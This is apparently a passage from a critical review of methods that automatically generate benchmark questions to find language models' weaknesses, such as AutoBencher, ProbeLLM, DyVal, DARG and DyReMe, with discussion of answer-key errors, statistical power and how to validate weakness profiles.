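With human-written questions, only Gemini Pro's weakness on Fordism clearly remained. In the other five cases the model returned to within two places of its usual rank. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the same trends appear with human-written questions. The human-written sets did have a higher average novelty than the MMLU subjects (0.30 against 0.13), but a test of 50 questions can produce novelty of that size by chance.

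The topics were also easier than they had seemed. Average difficulty was 0.22 on the human-written questions, compared with 0.41 on GPT-4's questions and 0.19 on MMLU. The crowdworkers may have written easier questions than the topics allowed, or GPT-4's questions may have been hard for reasons unrelated to the topics. A sample from the Permian set supports the second explanation. One question is about what happened to the ammonoids, a group of shelled sea animals, and the answer key mentions only an extinction pulse 10 million years before the main extinction. A model that described their losses in the main extinction could easily be marked wrong.

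### The crowdworker checks

Li and colleagues also asked people to check the answer keys. GPT-4 picked the paragraph of the Wikipedia article that seemed to contain the answer, and a crowdworker checked the key against it. If the paragraph didn't contain the answer, another crowdworker checked the full article. Computer science PhD students checked the mathematics answers. The error rates were 3.0% in mathematics, 3.3% in economics, 6.7% in science and 7.2% in history, or about 5% on average. Li and colleagues compare this with the 1–5% typical of human-made datasets.

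Too few answer keys are wrong to explain most of the failures. Gemini Pro missed 74% of the Permian questions, so even if it lost a point on every question with a wrong key, those questions would account for only about 9% of its misses. However, the check only tests whether the answer agrees with Wikipedia, so a vague question with one arbitrary but correct answer, like the one about ammonoids, would pass.

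Crowdworkers rated the salience of AutoBencher's economics questions and two MMLU economics sets on a five-point scale of importance. AutoBencher's questions averaged 2.11 and MMLU's 1.87, which Li and colleagues describe as similar. AutoBencher's ratings were more spread out, with 12% of its questions given the top rating, compared with 3% for MMLU, and 10% rated as having no importance, compared with 2%. This fits the worry that a popular topic can still yield trivial questions.

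### What later systems kept and changed

These results are for models from early 2024, the strongest of which were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Laboratories have since released far more capable models, so Gemini Pro's trouble with Fordism is no evidence of how Google's current models perform. The method remains more relevant than the findings, though later systems have replaced parts of it.

Some later systems keep AutoBencher's idea that the user declares what a test should contain and a program builds it. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) turns a written specification into software-engineering problems at $0.79 each, but it does not search for a model's weaknesses. Of the 198 problems that Bouzenia and Pradel checked, 180 met every criterion, compared with 10 of 200 from a general-purpose coding agent.

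*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) keeps the loop but revises a whole benchmark at each step instead of a list of topics. An agent proposes tasks, other agents try to solve them, and judges review the result. A revision becomes the new starting point only if the judges accept it and the solvers' score does not rise. AutoBencher's search lacks the quality check that the judges provide. The paper warns that a fixed set of solvers may lead to a benchmark that is "adversarially hard for particular models".

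*ArenaBencher* (2025) starts from an existing benchmark's items and has a model write new ones that test the same skill at a similar difficulty. This makes it easier to say what the new items measure, but the method is unlikely to find a weakness in a subject that the original benchmark leaves out.

Topics can also be chosen more systematically. AutoBencher's generator tries about 20 topics per search and chooses them by intuition. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) argue that such intuition is unreliable, because a model may handle Baroque music theory well but fail on concrete masonry. They list thousands of topics in advance and treat the search as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machines to play with a limited number of coins. Here the machines are topics, each play draws one sample,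 and the payoff is how badly the models do on it.

Their best strategy sometimes samples an untried topic and otherwise returns to the topic with the highest average difficulty so far. A cap on the number of samples per topic keeps it from using all its samples on one topic. For factual questions, the strategy found topics nearly as hard as the hardest on the list after trying about 10% of some 130,000 subtopics.

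Xu and colleagues measure difficulty as an average over several models or settings, and their search has no novelty term, so it tends to find topics that are hard for all the models. In their translation experiment, the ten hardest topics for Gemini ranked on average about 10th for Google Translate and 31st for Gemma, another Google model, out of roughly 3,000. This overlap is reassuring if the aim is a harder general test, but less useful to a developer who wants to know where one model is unusually weak.

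SEA, the system in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025), searches through Wikipedia paragraphs instead of proposing topics. It starts with 40 random paragraphs and has GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions on each, with several rewordings so that a wrong answer caused by one awkward phrasing does not count as a gap in knowledge. When the target model fails more than half of the questions on a paragraph, SEA retrieves paragraphs similar in meaning and repeats the process with them. It stops searching near a failed paragraph if the similar paragraphs it retrieves are easy for the target.

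Song and colleagues compared SEA with AutoBencher on eight models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The average error rate was 38% on SEA's questions and 30% on AutoBencher's, and SEA's cost per error was about a ninth of AutoBencher's. The comparison probably favours SEA because it searched separately for each model, while AutoBencher used one set of 2,000 questions for all of them. SEA also optimises only the error rate and has no filter for importance.

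SEA depends on failures clustering, so that a paragraph similar to a failed one is also likely to be hard. In Song and colleagues' experiments, choosing paragraphs this way found more errors than choosing them at random. Xu and colleagues tried a related idea, estimating a topic's difficulty from topics with similar keywords, and it did no better than their simpler strategy. They take this as a sign that neighbouring topics are not similarly hard. The two results may be compatible, since SEA compares the meaning of paragraphs rather than the keywords of topics. Whether one failure predicts another seems to depend on how the program measures similarity.

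## Search from past errors: inferring a model's weaknesses and testing them

AutoBencher's generator receives only topic names and accuracies, so any guess it makes about why a topic was hard is unstated. Another family of methods starts from the target's individual errors and states a possible explanation for them. In the invented history test, the target scored 42% on the coinage crisis. Its wrong answers might all involve converting one coin into another, even though it dates the crisis and names the rulers correctly. The target could then be weak on early modern coinage or on converting units. These explanations predict different failures, so a generator can write questions that distinguish between them.

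These methods record the target model's errors on an existing test and use a model to guess what the errors have in common. They then generate new items that fit the guess and check whether the target fails those too. The result is a *weakness profile*, a description of the kinds of items the target fails.

### Task elicitation

Brown and colleagues call their method task elicitation. The target first takes an ordinary benchmark, the *seed evaluation*, and the program saves its step-by-step reasoning and answers. The generator, called the profiler, reads a mix of questions that the target got right and wrong. It is instructed to find a confusion in the target's reasoning and write a new question that exploits it.

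A new question is kept only if a judge finds it sound, a comparison of embeddings shows that it isn't a near-copy of an earlier question, and the target model answers it incorrectly. In one example, the generator guessed that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, overlooks sarcasm. The generator wrote a sarcastically cheerful complaint about a website full of vague opinions and labelled it impolite, but GPT-4o mini rated it polite.

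The program then turns the surviving questions into named *tasks*. A language model proposes short descriptions of the questions and of the guesses behind them, and the program merges duplicates. The program then adds descriptions one at a time, choosing the one that makes the collected text easiest for a small language model to predict. Brown and colleagues obtained hundreds of tasks this way, while an earlier method, Self-Challenge, produced eight. They rank the tasks by novelty, which favours tasks that strong models fail and weak ones pass.

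The naming step doesn't use the questions that the target got right, so a description can fit the failures without explaining them. The legal questions are about merger agreements, and their task descriptions include "contains cross-references", "uses precise legal definitions" and "uses passive voice for neutrality". Those would fit almost any merger agreement, including the ones in questions that the target got right. "Incorporates hypothetical scenarios", which Brown and colleagues highlight as a weakness of OpenAI's o3-mini, is more informative, but it wasn't compared with the correctly answered questions either.

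The profiles of different models are also hard to compare. Brown and colleagues mark which tasks the search found for each of five models, but the search wrote different questions for each model. A task may be missing from a model's profile only because the search never tried it on that model.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Forecasting questions do not need an answer key, because the program can check whether a model's forecasts agree with each other. The target estimates the probability of an event A (call it a), the probability of B if A happens (b), and the probability that both happen (c). The estimates are consistent if a × b = c. Brown and colleagues measure the violation as

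v = |ab − c| / √(ab[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] + c(1 − c) + β)

where β is a small constant. If a model gives A a 50% chance, B a 60% chance if A happens, and both together a 50% chance, the third figure should have been 30%, and v is about 0.32.

The search began with 100 such sets of questions. The generator received the 10 on which the target was least consistent, proposed hypotheses, and wrote five new sets for each hypothesis. It received the results and continued until 30 sets had a v above 0.30, then wrote 30 more like them. The average violation against GPT-4o depended heavily on the generator, at 0.62 with DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 with Llama-3.1-70B.

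One of the paper's main findings is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet exaggerates the link between quantum computing and AGI (human-level AI). However, after the first round, the generator's instructions suggested "technologies such as AGI, quantum computing, genetic engineering". Sonnet's inconsistency may be real, but because the researchers steered the search toward this topic, the finding is weak evidence that Sonnet does worse on it than on other topics.

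Questions can also be flawed when the test doesn't need an answer key. In one example answer in the generator's instructions, the conditional question asks about Dutch medals at the 2028 Olympics, but the fine print of the combined question refers to the 2028 World Championships. Because the questions are about different events, a perfectly consistent forecaster could give estimates that violate the equation.

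### When the target's reasoning helps

Brown and colleagues tested whether the generator benefits from reading the target's reasoning. They compared a version with the reasoning and right-or-wrong marks, a version with the marks alone, and a version with randomly selected questions. The reasoning consistently led to harder legal questions. It generally did not help on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around popular misconceptions, and it did not help on classifying politeness.

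A likely explanation is that the target's reasoning on a legal question shows which clause it misread, whereas its reasoning about a popular misconception may just repeat the misconception. That would limit the approach to tasks where the target's written steps contain the mistake.

"Harder" in this experiment means that the target failed more often, which could also happen because of wrong answer keys. In one of the paper's example legal questions, the contract excuses inaccurate statements unless they would seriously harm the company, but the key says that the statements must be accurate "without regard to any exceptions". The judge's instructions also allow questions with minor factual errors.

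A profile written without the adaptive loop can be nearly as useful. Brown and colleagues gave the generator a "report card", a summary of the target's answers and reasoning on the original test. On hallucination questions, this produced questions about as hard as the adaptive loop's, but took nearly twice as many model calls. The adaptive loop also needs a lot of compute, using about a million input tokens (word fragments) to produce around 50 successful questions.

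### Which failures carry over to other models

Weaker models such as Llama-3.1-70B generally also failed questions aimed at a strong model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. Legal questions aimed at one model often caused others to fail too. Questions that most models fail are a poor profile of any one model's weaknesses. A weaker model also fails more often in general, so its failure rate on these questions means little unless compared with its usual rate on questions of the same kind. Almost every model will also appear to fail a question whose answer key is wrong.

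The exception was o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on the forecasting questions. Although it did well on standard benchmarks, the questions aimed at it were disproportionately easy compared with those aimed at much weaker models. Brown and colleagues suggest that o1-mini is a weak forecaster. That would explain the easy questions, because the search stops once it has enough violations, and the generator never has to write hard questions if the target contradicts itself on easy ones. So whether questions transfer probably depends on how good the target is at the particular task, and general benchmark scores can be a poor guide to that.

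### Hypotheses about mathematics

Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, start with a stricter definition of failure. They had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct try every problem in the MATH benchmark five times and kept only the problems it got wrong every time. This removes most careless slips, but a problem the model solves 30% of the time still has about a one-in-six chance of being kept. A problem with a wrong answer key will normally be kept too, because correct answers to it are marked wrong.

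Another model then reads the problems the target got wrong and proposes hypotheses, for example that the target tends to fail on problems that combine geometry with algebra. The program scores each hypothesis by its accuracy, the share of problems for which it correctly predicts whether the target was right.

This score has two weaknesses. First, Fu and colleagues describe the scoring set as the failed problems. If it contains no solved problems, a hypothesis can score well just by applying to most problems. Suppose algebra makes up 60% of the failures and 60% of all MATH problems. The hypothesis "fails on algebra" would then score about 60%, even though the target fails on algebra no more often than on other problems. Second, the model that applies the hypothesis also sees the problem and the target's answer, so it can check the mathematics itself and reach the right verdict even if the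 hypothesis is poor.

Fu and colleagues compared five lists of concepts that could be used in the hypotheses. The baseline list, from earlier work, has more than 100 overlapping skills, including five separate entries for complex numbers. The other four range from seven broad subjects, such as algebra and geometry, to fine-grained skills. For each list, they took the two most accurate hypotheses and had Llama write new problems to match. Three stronger models supplied the answer keys, which the researchers checked by hand. Llama then attempted 20 problems per hypothesis. For comparison, it solves 77% of the problems in MATH.

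| Concept list | Most accurate hypothesis | Solved | Second hypothesis | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (over 100 skills) | Calculation and conversion | 90% | Coordinate geometry with graph reading | 95% |
| Very coarse | Geometry with algebra | 70% | Prealgebra with algebra | 90% |
| Coarse | Modular arithmetic, divisibility and integer properties | 45% | Spatial reasoning and geometric theorems | 60% |
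| Medium | Function evaluation and composition | 90% | Linear equations and systems | 95% |
| Fine | Function evaluation and basic transformations | 55% | Integer arithmetic | 95% |

The headline result of 45% is 9 problems solved out of 20, so the true solve rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. Even so, the low score is probably not due to chance. If Llama's true rate were 77% on all ten sets, a score of 45% or lower on any of them would turn up in only about one experiment in 50.

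The other results are much less impressive. Six of the ten hypotheses led to problems that were easier than MATH, and average accuracy across all ten sets was 78.5%, slightly above the 77% on MATH. Only the sets at 45% and 55% are clearly harder than MATH. For the set at 60%, a true accuracy of 77% is still just within the plausible range. A better baseline would be problems that Llama wrote without a hypothesis. If these are typically easier than MATH, as the six easy sets suggest, the comparison with MATH understates how unusual the two hard sets are.

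Fu and colleagues conclude that more accurate hypotheses lead to harder problems, since the top hypothesis produced harder problems than the second on all five lists. Coin flips would give five wins out of five about 3% of the time, but two of the wins were by a single problem. They also report that solve rates fall and then rise again as the concepts become finer. The list averages are 80%, 52.5%, 92.5% and 75%, so the rate falls again at the last step, which doesn't fit that pattern.

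Llama solved 90% of the problems for one of the two hypotheses about function evaluation and 55% for the other, although their labels are nearly the same. Either the second part of each label matters a great deal, or the difficulty comes from something neither label mentions.

### Tree search for groups of failures

*ProbeLLM* uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs, to divide its effort between looking for new weaknesses and examining those it has found. Each node in the tree is a question that the target model has already answered, and the program adds a new question by branching off an existing one.

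The search branches in two ways. In a broad step, the program groups the earlier questions by meaning, gives the generator one from each group, and prompts it to write a question on a different topic. In a local step, the generator changes a detail of the current question, such as a name, to test whether the failure persists.

To choose the next branch, the program calculates

score = p + β√(ln N / n)

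where p is the share of questions grown from that branch that the target failed, n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to its parent, and β sets how much the search favours little-explored branches. Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent has had 12 visits. A branch with 6 failures in 10 visits scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85, while one with 1 failure in 2 visits scores 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06. The program picks the second because it knows less about it.

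*ProbeLLM*'s generator can run Python code and search the web to work out the answer key. With GPT-5.2 as the generator and a budget of 100 questions per benchmark, the target models' error rates ranged from 31% to 90% across 12 targets and five seed benchmarks. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, error rates were 71–90% with *ProbeLLM*, 38–67% with AutoDetect, an earlier weakness finder, and 35–46% with PAIR, a method designed to get models to break safety rules. Each test question cost less than 10 cents.

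The paper also tried two other generators, and the table shows the average error rate of four targets with each.

| Target | Generator: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Generator: Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

The paper presents these results as evidence that the method doesn't depend on its generator. But every target made more errors on questions from Llama-3.3-70B, the weaker of the two generators. A better explanation may be that Llama-3.3-70B wrote more faulty questions or answer keys, and the resulting errors were counted as failures of the target. An audit of both sets of questions could show whether this happened.

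### From failures to failure modes

*ProbeLLM* defines a *failure mode* as a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. To find these patterns, GPT-5.2 writes a short description of what went wrong in each failure, and the program groups the failures by both question and error. Grouping by question alone would mostly sort them by topic.

For each group, the program then gives a model a few typical failures and some at the edge of the group, pairing each edge case with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. The model uses these examples to describe the failure mode. The pairs are an advantage over task elicitation, which bases its descriptions only on failures. If the target can add fractions but not mixed numbers, such a pair should stop the model from describing the weakness too broadly as "fails at arithmetic".

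The search found 10 to 19 groups of failures in each of four models, compared with two to six among their failures on the original benchmarks. But 32% of Grok 4.1 Fast's failures and 50.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's belonged to no group. The groups also depend somewhat on the settings of the clustering program. When the researchers varied the settings, pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. They call this high, but at the lower end nearly half of the settings separate a typical pair.

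Five annotators, four of them PhD students, checked samples of the results. They judged 93.6% of the answer keys correct and rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness and 4.5 for usefulness. But they compared each description with failures from the group it summarised, so the ratings show that the descriptions were good summaries, not whether the model would fail on new questions of that kind.

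The paper's mathematical argument has a similar gap. It assumes that each question around a failure has at least some probability p of failing, and proves that n local variations will then find another failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2 and n = 10, that is 89%. But a model that fails 20% of all questions, regardless of subject, would also satisfy the assumption, so the search would "confirm" a failure mode around almost any mistake. A second failure is evidence of a local weakness only if the failure rate nearby is higher than the model's usual rate.

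Some of the groups also look more like topics than causes. As OpenAI's models improved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, the number of groups fell from 16 to 5. One of those five concerned "hyperfine splitting", a detail of a chemical measurement technique. A developer can see from this group where GPT-5.2 went wrong, but not whether it lacked a fact, misapplied a formula or miscalculated.

### Checking a diagnosis by giving advice

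*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests the diagnosis by acting on it. In a format like a job interview, GPT-4.1 marks the target's answers to three questions from an existing benchmark, then asks up to three rounds of follow-up questions on related material. The target's average score sets the difficulty of the follow-ups. A correct answer earns 1 point on an easy question, 1.5 on a medium one and 2 on a hard one. An average of up to 0.5 leads to easy follow-ups, above 0.5 and up to 1 to medium ones, and above 1 to hard ones.

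GPT-4.1 then writes advice about the gaps it has found, without giving the answers, and the target tries the original questions again. On medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 92.8% for GLM-4-Flash, a small Chinese model, and from 85.0% to 92.4% for GPT-4.1 itself.

Shi and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the system finds real deficiencies. The follow-up questions seem to contribute something, since GLM-4-Flash reached only 86.5% with advice based on the original answers alone. But the advice comes from a model that knows which questions the target missed, and a hint can help without a correct diagnosis. Even learning that its first answer was wrong lets a model rule out one of the options. A useful control would be to give the target advice written for a different model. If that helped just as much, the advice would be useful but poorly matched to the target's own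 weaknesses. Shi and colleagues do report that the advice helps with questions beyond the original ones, which is closer to what a diagnosis should achieve.

In a related experiment in *ProbeLLM*, training on the discovered failures improved two models on error-prone questions and left their general benchmark scores stable. Again, this shows that the failures were fixable, but it doesn't confirm the described cause, because training on examples can work even if that description is wrong.

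### What would show that a profile is right

A profile predicts which items a model will tend to fail, so the natural way to test it is to write new items. The model should fail at about the predicted rate on items that fit the profile, and at its usual rate on similar items that don't. The researchers have to keep all the new items, including those the model gets right.

Brown and colleagues dropped the successes and did not compare the tasks with similar items outside them. Fu and colleagues measured solve rates on new problems without selecting for failure, but they did not test neighbouring problems. Chen and colleagues' tournament included both kinds of item, but it tested broad subjects instead of explanations.

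Even a profile that predicts failures correctly may misstate their cause. For example, a model might be asked how many positive integers below 1,000 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 4 when divided by 9. The smallest is 31 and the rest follow at intervals of 63, so there are 16. The model could do all the modular arithmetic correctly but miscount the list as 15, and the benchmark would still record a failure on a modular arithmetic problem.

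Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses identify associations, and they list three other possible causes of the errors. The tested model may have trouble with a particular wording and succeed if someone rephrases the problem. It may lose track in long solutions, or it may lack an auxiliary skill, as when a geometry problem requires solving a system of equations. Their instructions forbid the model that proposes hypotheses to mention reasons or anything beyond the listed concepts, so it could not have proposed any of these explanations, even if one fitted the errors better.

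New items can distinguish between these explanations if they vary one feature at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the failures on modular arithmetic.

| New items | If the cause is modular arithmetic | If the cause is length | If the cause is counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, short, no counting | Many failures | Few | Few |
| Modular arithmetic, long, no counting | Many | Many | Few |
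| Modular arithmetic, short, with counting | Many | Few | Many |
| Algebra, long, no counting | Few | Many | Few |
| Algebra, short, with counting | Few | Few | Many |

The first row is the most useful because only the original label predicts many failures there. If the model solves nearly all of those problems, the label describes something correlated with the failures, not their cause. Causes can also combine. For example, a model might fail on modular arithmetic problems only when they are long, and the second row would then have a higher failure rate than the first and fourth.

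Such a test needs more items than most of these studies use. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 55% and 25% requires about 40 items of each kind, or about 200 for the five rows. Detecting the difference between 50% and 40% would take nearly 400 of each kind. Having a different model write the items also helps rule out quirks of the original generator.

Someone also has to decide which items fit the description, which is hard for descriptions like "function evaluation" or "precise legal definitions". If the people or models sorting the items can see the results, they may interpret the description narrowly for items the target got right and broadly for items it got wrong. Sorting the items before the target answers them avoids this. If two people cannot agree on the sorting, the description is too vague to test.

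## Generation by rule: questions whose complexity is set by a parameter

A description like "modular arithmetic, long, no counting" is easier to test if a program writes the questions, because the program can fix each feature exactly. In several generators, the user chooses a setting, such as the number of steps in the solution, and the program builds a question to match. The program can often compute the answer too, so the answer key does not depend on a language model's memory.

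### DyVal: a graph turned into words

*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds each question from a *directed acyclic graph*, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. For arithmetic, the graph is a tree. The bottom points hold random whole numbers from 1 to 10, and every other point holds an operation such as addition, multiplication or squaring. *Depth* is the number of levels in the tree, and *width* is the number of inputs to each operation.

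A tree of depth 3 and width 2 has four leaves and three operations. Suppose the program draws 3, 5, 2 and 4 for the leaves, and two additions and a multiplication for the operations. The question is then "A is 3, B is 5, C is 2, D is 4, E is the sum of A and B, F is the sum of C and D, and G is the product of E and F. What is G?" The program computes E = 8, F = 6 and G = 48 from the same tree.

Adding a level replaces each leaf with another operation on two numbers. DyVal would draw new numbers, but the examples in this table all equal 48 so that they are easier to compare. The last column is for a hypothetical model that gets each operation right 97% of the time.

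| Depth | Leaves | Operations | Example | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 × 6 | 97% |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | (3 + 5) × (2 + 4) | 91% |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | ((1 + 2) + (9 − 4)) × ((6 − 4) + (2 × 2)) | 81% |

A fifth level would lower the chance to 63%. No single operation gets harder, so length is mistaken for difficulty, as in tedious counting tasks. DyVal's settings for shuffling the order in which points are described, adding links between them or inserting irrelevant descriptions are less open to this objection. The same method also produces logic puzzles and questions about whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

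Random drawing protects against leaks only if there are many possible questions. For k operations, n possible leaf values, depth d and width w, the number of different trees is

k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) × n^(w^(d−1))

With six operations, ten values, depth 4 and width 2, there are about 28 trillion possible trees. At depth 2 there are only 600. Zhu and colleagues draw 500 items per test, so an arithmetic test at the easiest setting would contain only about 340 different trees. The easiest true-or-false logic setting allows only 12 trees. Extra links and descriptions add some variety, but the protection is weak for the simplest questions.

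The results from 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 did best, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's arithmetic accuracy fell by 23% between the easiest and hardest of four settings. Four smaller models, including the mathematics model WizardMath-13B, scored zero on all seven tasks. This suggests that they failed to put their answers inside the brackets that the test required, since guessing would earn about 50% on the true-or-false tasks. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest that contamination or poor training data had inflated these models' scores on older benchmarks.

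Eighty-two people with at least a bachelor's degree also answered the hardest mathematics and logic questions, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat the average person on most tasks. Seven operations on unnamed quantities are tiring for a person without scratch paper, so a high complexity setting does not necessarily produce a question that people would call hard.

### Starting from existing questions

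DyVal's questions read like a list of definitions. Zhu and colleagues considered having GPT-4 turn them into realistic stories but left this for later because the results would be hard to verify. In *DARG*, Zhang, Chen and Yang (2024) found a way to check such stories. They start with a natural question, usually from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-4 Turbo extracts the question's reasoning graph, in which numbers are points and operations are arrows. A program calculates the answer from the graph, and if it differs from the original answer, GPT-4 Turbo tries again.

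The program then enlarges the graph. To add depth, it splits a starting number in two. For example, a girl who has 12 apples might instead buy 7 and pick 5. GPT-4 Turbo turns the new graph into a word problem in the style of the original. A model that can run code then solves the problem, and DARG accepts it only if this answer matches the one from the graph.

These checks catch most writing errors, but can miss some. A wrong graph can produce the right number by accident, and the model that solves the written problem can share the writer's misreading. When Zhang, Chen and Yang sorted a sample of GPT-4 Turbo's failures, they included a category for incorrect answer keys and other miscellaneous causes.

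Claude 3 Opus solved 95% of the original problems, but its accuracy dropped by 54.2% when the problems were made four levels deeper. Zhang, Chen and Yang infer that the high score on the fixed test did not reflect the model's actual ability. A simpler explanation is that the new problems are much longer. GSM8K problems correspond to trees of depth 2 or 3, so adding four levels more than doubles the depth.

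Increasing a parameter did not always make the questions harder, either. On a task about closing brackets in the right order, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral-8x22B did better when the input was made modestly longer, and got worse only with larger increases. Another task asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. With 16 extra steps, nearly all models lost more than 40% of their accuracy on questions where the answer was yes, but stayed about as accurate where it was no. The researchers suggest confirmation bias as the cause, but a model that loses count will usually conclude that it has ended up somewhere else, which would produce the same pattern.

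Other systems from 2024 rewrite questions without extracting a graph. DyVal 2, described in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024), uses one model to rewrite a question according to principles such as paraphrasing the question, paraphrasing the answer options and changing their order, and another model to judge the result. *Benchmark Self-Evolving* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) uses several cooperating models and six operations, which vary the question, add noise to its context or test a smaller skill needed to solve it.

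These systems control difficulty much less precisely, because nobody can say in advance whether a paraphrase plus a reordering is harder than an added distraction, or by how much. *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (2025) therefore classes Benchmark Self-Evolving with methods that mainly test robustness, meaning whether a model's answers stay the same when a question's form changes. Reordering the options is safe because ordinary code does it. The other rewrites depend on a language model to preserve the answer, and Zhang, Chen and Yang object that prompting alone cannot guarantee this.

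### Answers computed by code

*Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, June 2025) presents DRE-Bench, a set of number-grid puzzles written without language models. The model being tested sees a few input grids with their outputs and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. For each of 36 tasks, annotators wrote a generator program that draws input grids and a solver program that computes the correct outputs. The settings vary by task and include how far an object moves (1 to 30 squares), its angle of rotation and the number of planning steps.

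The tasks have four levels, taken from a psychological theory of reasoning. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Attributes (size, count, shape) | Spatial rules | Sequences and planning | Physical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 58.8% | 58.4% | 44.1% | 8.0% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 58.9% | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9% | 62.8% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

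The levels are only a rough guide to how hard a task is. DeepSeek-R1 did better on spatial rules than on attributes, and within the spatial level o1 scored 93% on rotation and 7% on symmetry. The settings within a single task are easier to interpret. On planning tasks, most models solved the simplest cases but failed once a plan needed two steps.

Yang and colleagues describe the answers as 100% correct because code produces them. This is nearly true, but a bug in a solver would make the answers to a whole task wrong, and the code guarantees the output only under the intended rule. If the examples also fit another rule, a model can reason well and still be marked wrong. This may explain some of the near-zero scores on physical concepts, and testing people on the same puzzles would help settle whether it does.

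Someone has to write two programs for each new task, which takes work and limits the method to tasks whose rules a program can apply.

### Medical cases with traps

DyReMe, the system in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), generates diagnostic questions using reference works and language models, because medicine has no solver that can compute a diagnosis from a patient's complaint. It starts from a case with a known diagnosis and searches a medical encyclopedia for a disease with similar symptoms. It then adds one of four traps, such as a patient's wrong self-diagnosis or a distracting medical history. It also rewrites the complaint in the words of a particular kind of patient, and a model checks the questions and sends faulty ones back for revision.

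DyReMe was compared with DyVal 2 and Benchmark Self-Evolving, using GPT-4.1 as the generator for all three and the same three Chinese datasets as seeds. Each score averages three rates, which are how often the correct diagnosis was a model's first answer, among its first three answers, and among its first five.

| Model | Seed questions | Benchmark Self-Evolving | DyVal 2 | DyReMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
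| GPT-5 | 73.8 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 69.5 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 73.0 | 69.7 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 57.9 |

Across all 11 models, scores rose by about 1% with Benchmark Self-Evolving and fell by about 4% with DyVal 2 and 10% with DyReMe. Rewriting a medical question seems to do little to make it harder unless the rewrite adds something misleading. As the number of questions generated from each of 100 seeds grew, the two older systems, Benchmark Self-Evolving and DyVal 2, soon produced near-copies, while DyReMe's questions became repetitive more slowly.

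DyReMe lowers the models' scores by fairly similar amounts, and the top three models on the seed questions remain the top three in the same order. Its results are therefore of little use for identifying any one model's particular weaknesses.

Its answer keys are also less certain to be correct than computed ones, because it keeps the seed case's diagnosis after adding material designed to suggest a different disease. If that material is convincing enough, the added disease may become the better diagnosis. Three experts rated samples of the questions 3.89 out of 5 for rationality and clinical relevance, against 3.97 for the originals. These ratings are reassuring about the questions' general quality, but they don't establish that the original diagnosis is still the best answer to each new question.

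### An exception that reacts to the model

DyVal, DARG, the rewriting systems, DRE-Bench and DyReMe vary their questions according to a setting or a list of operations, not a particular model, so they are dynamic but not adaptive. ATAD, an agent system that Yoa, Yoon and colleagues describe in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (February 2026), has no numerical setting for complexity, and its difficulty depends on what a particular model can solve.

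A "teacher" model writes an easy problem, typically a passage in which one sentence does not fit. An "orchestrator" model checks that the problem is clear and has a valid answer. If a "student" model solves it, the teacher writes a harder version, which the orchestrator also checks. The process ends when the student fails or the teacher reaches the limit on attempts.

Yoa and colleagues ran it with four models, each playing all three roles, and tested 12 models on the resulting problems. They report that accuracy fell by an average of 37.3 points between the first and final versions of the problems, but the average drop calculated from their accuracy figures is about 28 points.

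GPT-4o solved 72.4% of the final problems generated with it as the student. Part of the reason is that the system keeps the last valid problem when the teacher cannot write a harder one, even if the student solved it. More oddly, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B all scored between 71.9% and 72.9%. If the search had found weaknesses specific to GPT-4o, the other models should have done noticeably better. The final problems need a closer look because the similar scores could mean that the unsolved problems are hard for every model, or that about a quarter of the set has wrong or ambiguous answers.

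GPT-4o, acting as a reviewer, approved 87% of the problems made with the orchestrator and 38% of those made without it. Accuracy also rose from 68.3% to 72.4% with it, so some of the apparent difficulty had come from bad questions. But the orchestrator in these runs was the same model that wrote the problems, so it may make the same mistakes.

### Rules compared with model-written items

| Generator | What changes the difficulty | Source of the answer key | Uses the target's results |
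|---|---|---|---|
| DyVal | Depth, width, extra links | Computed from the graph | No |
| DARG | Size of an existing problem's graph | Computed, then checked against the text | No |
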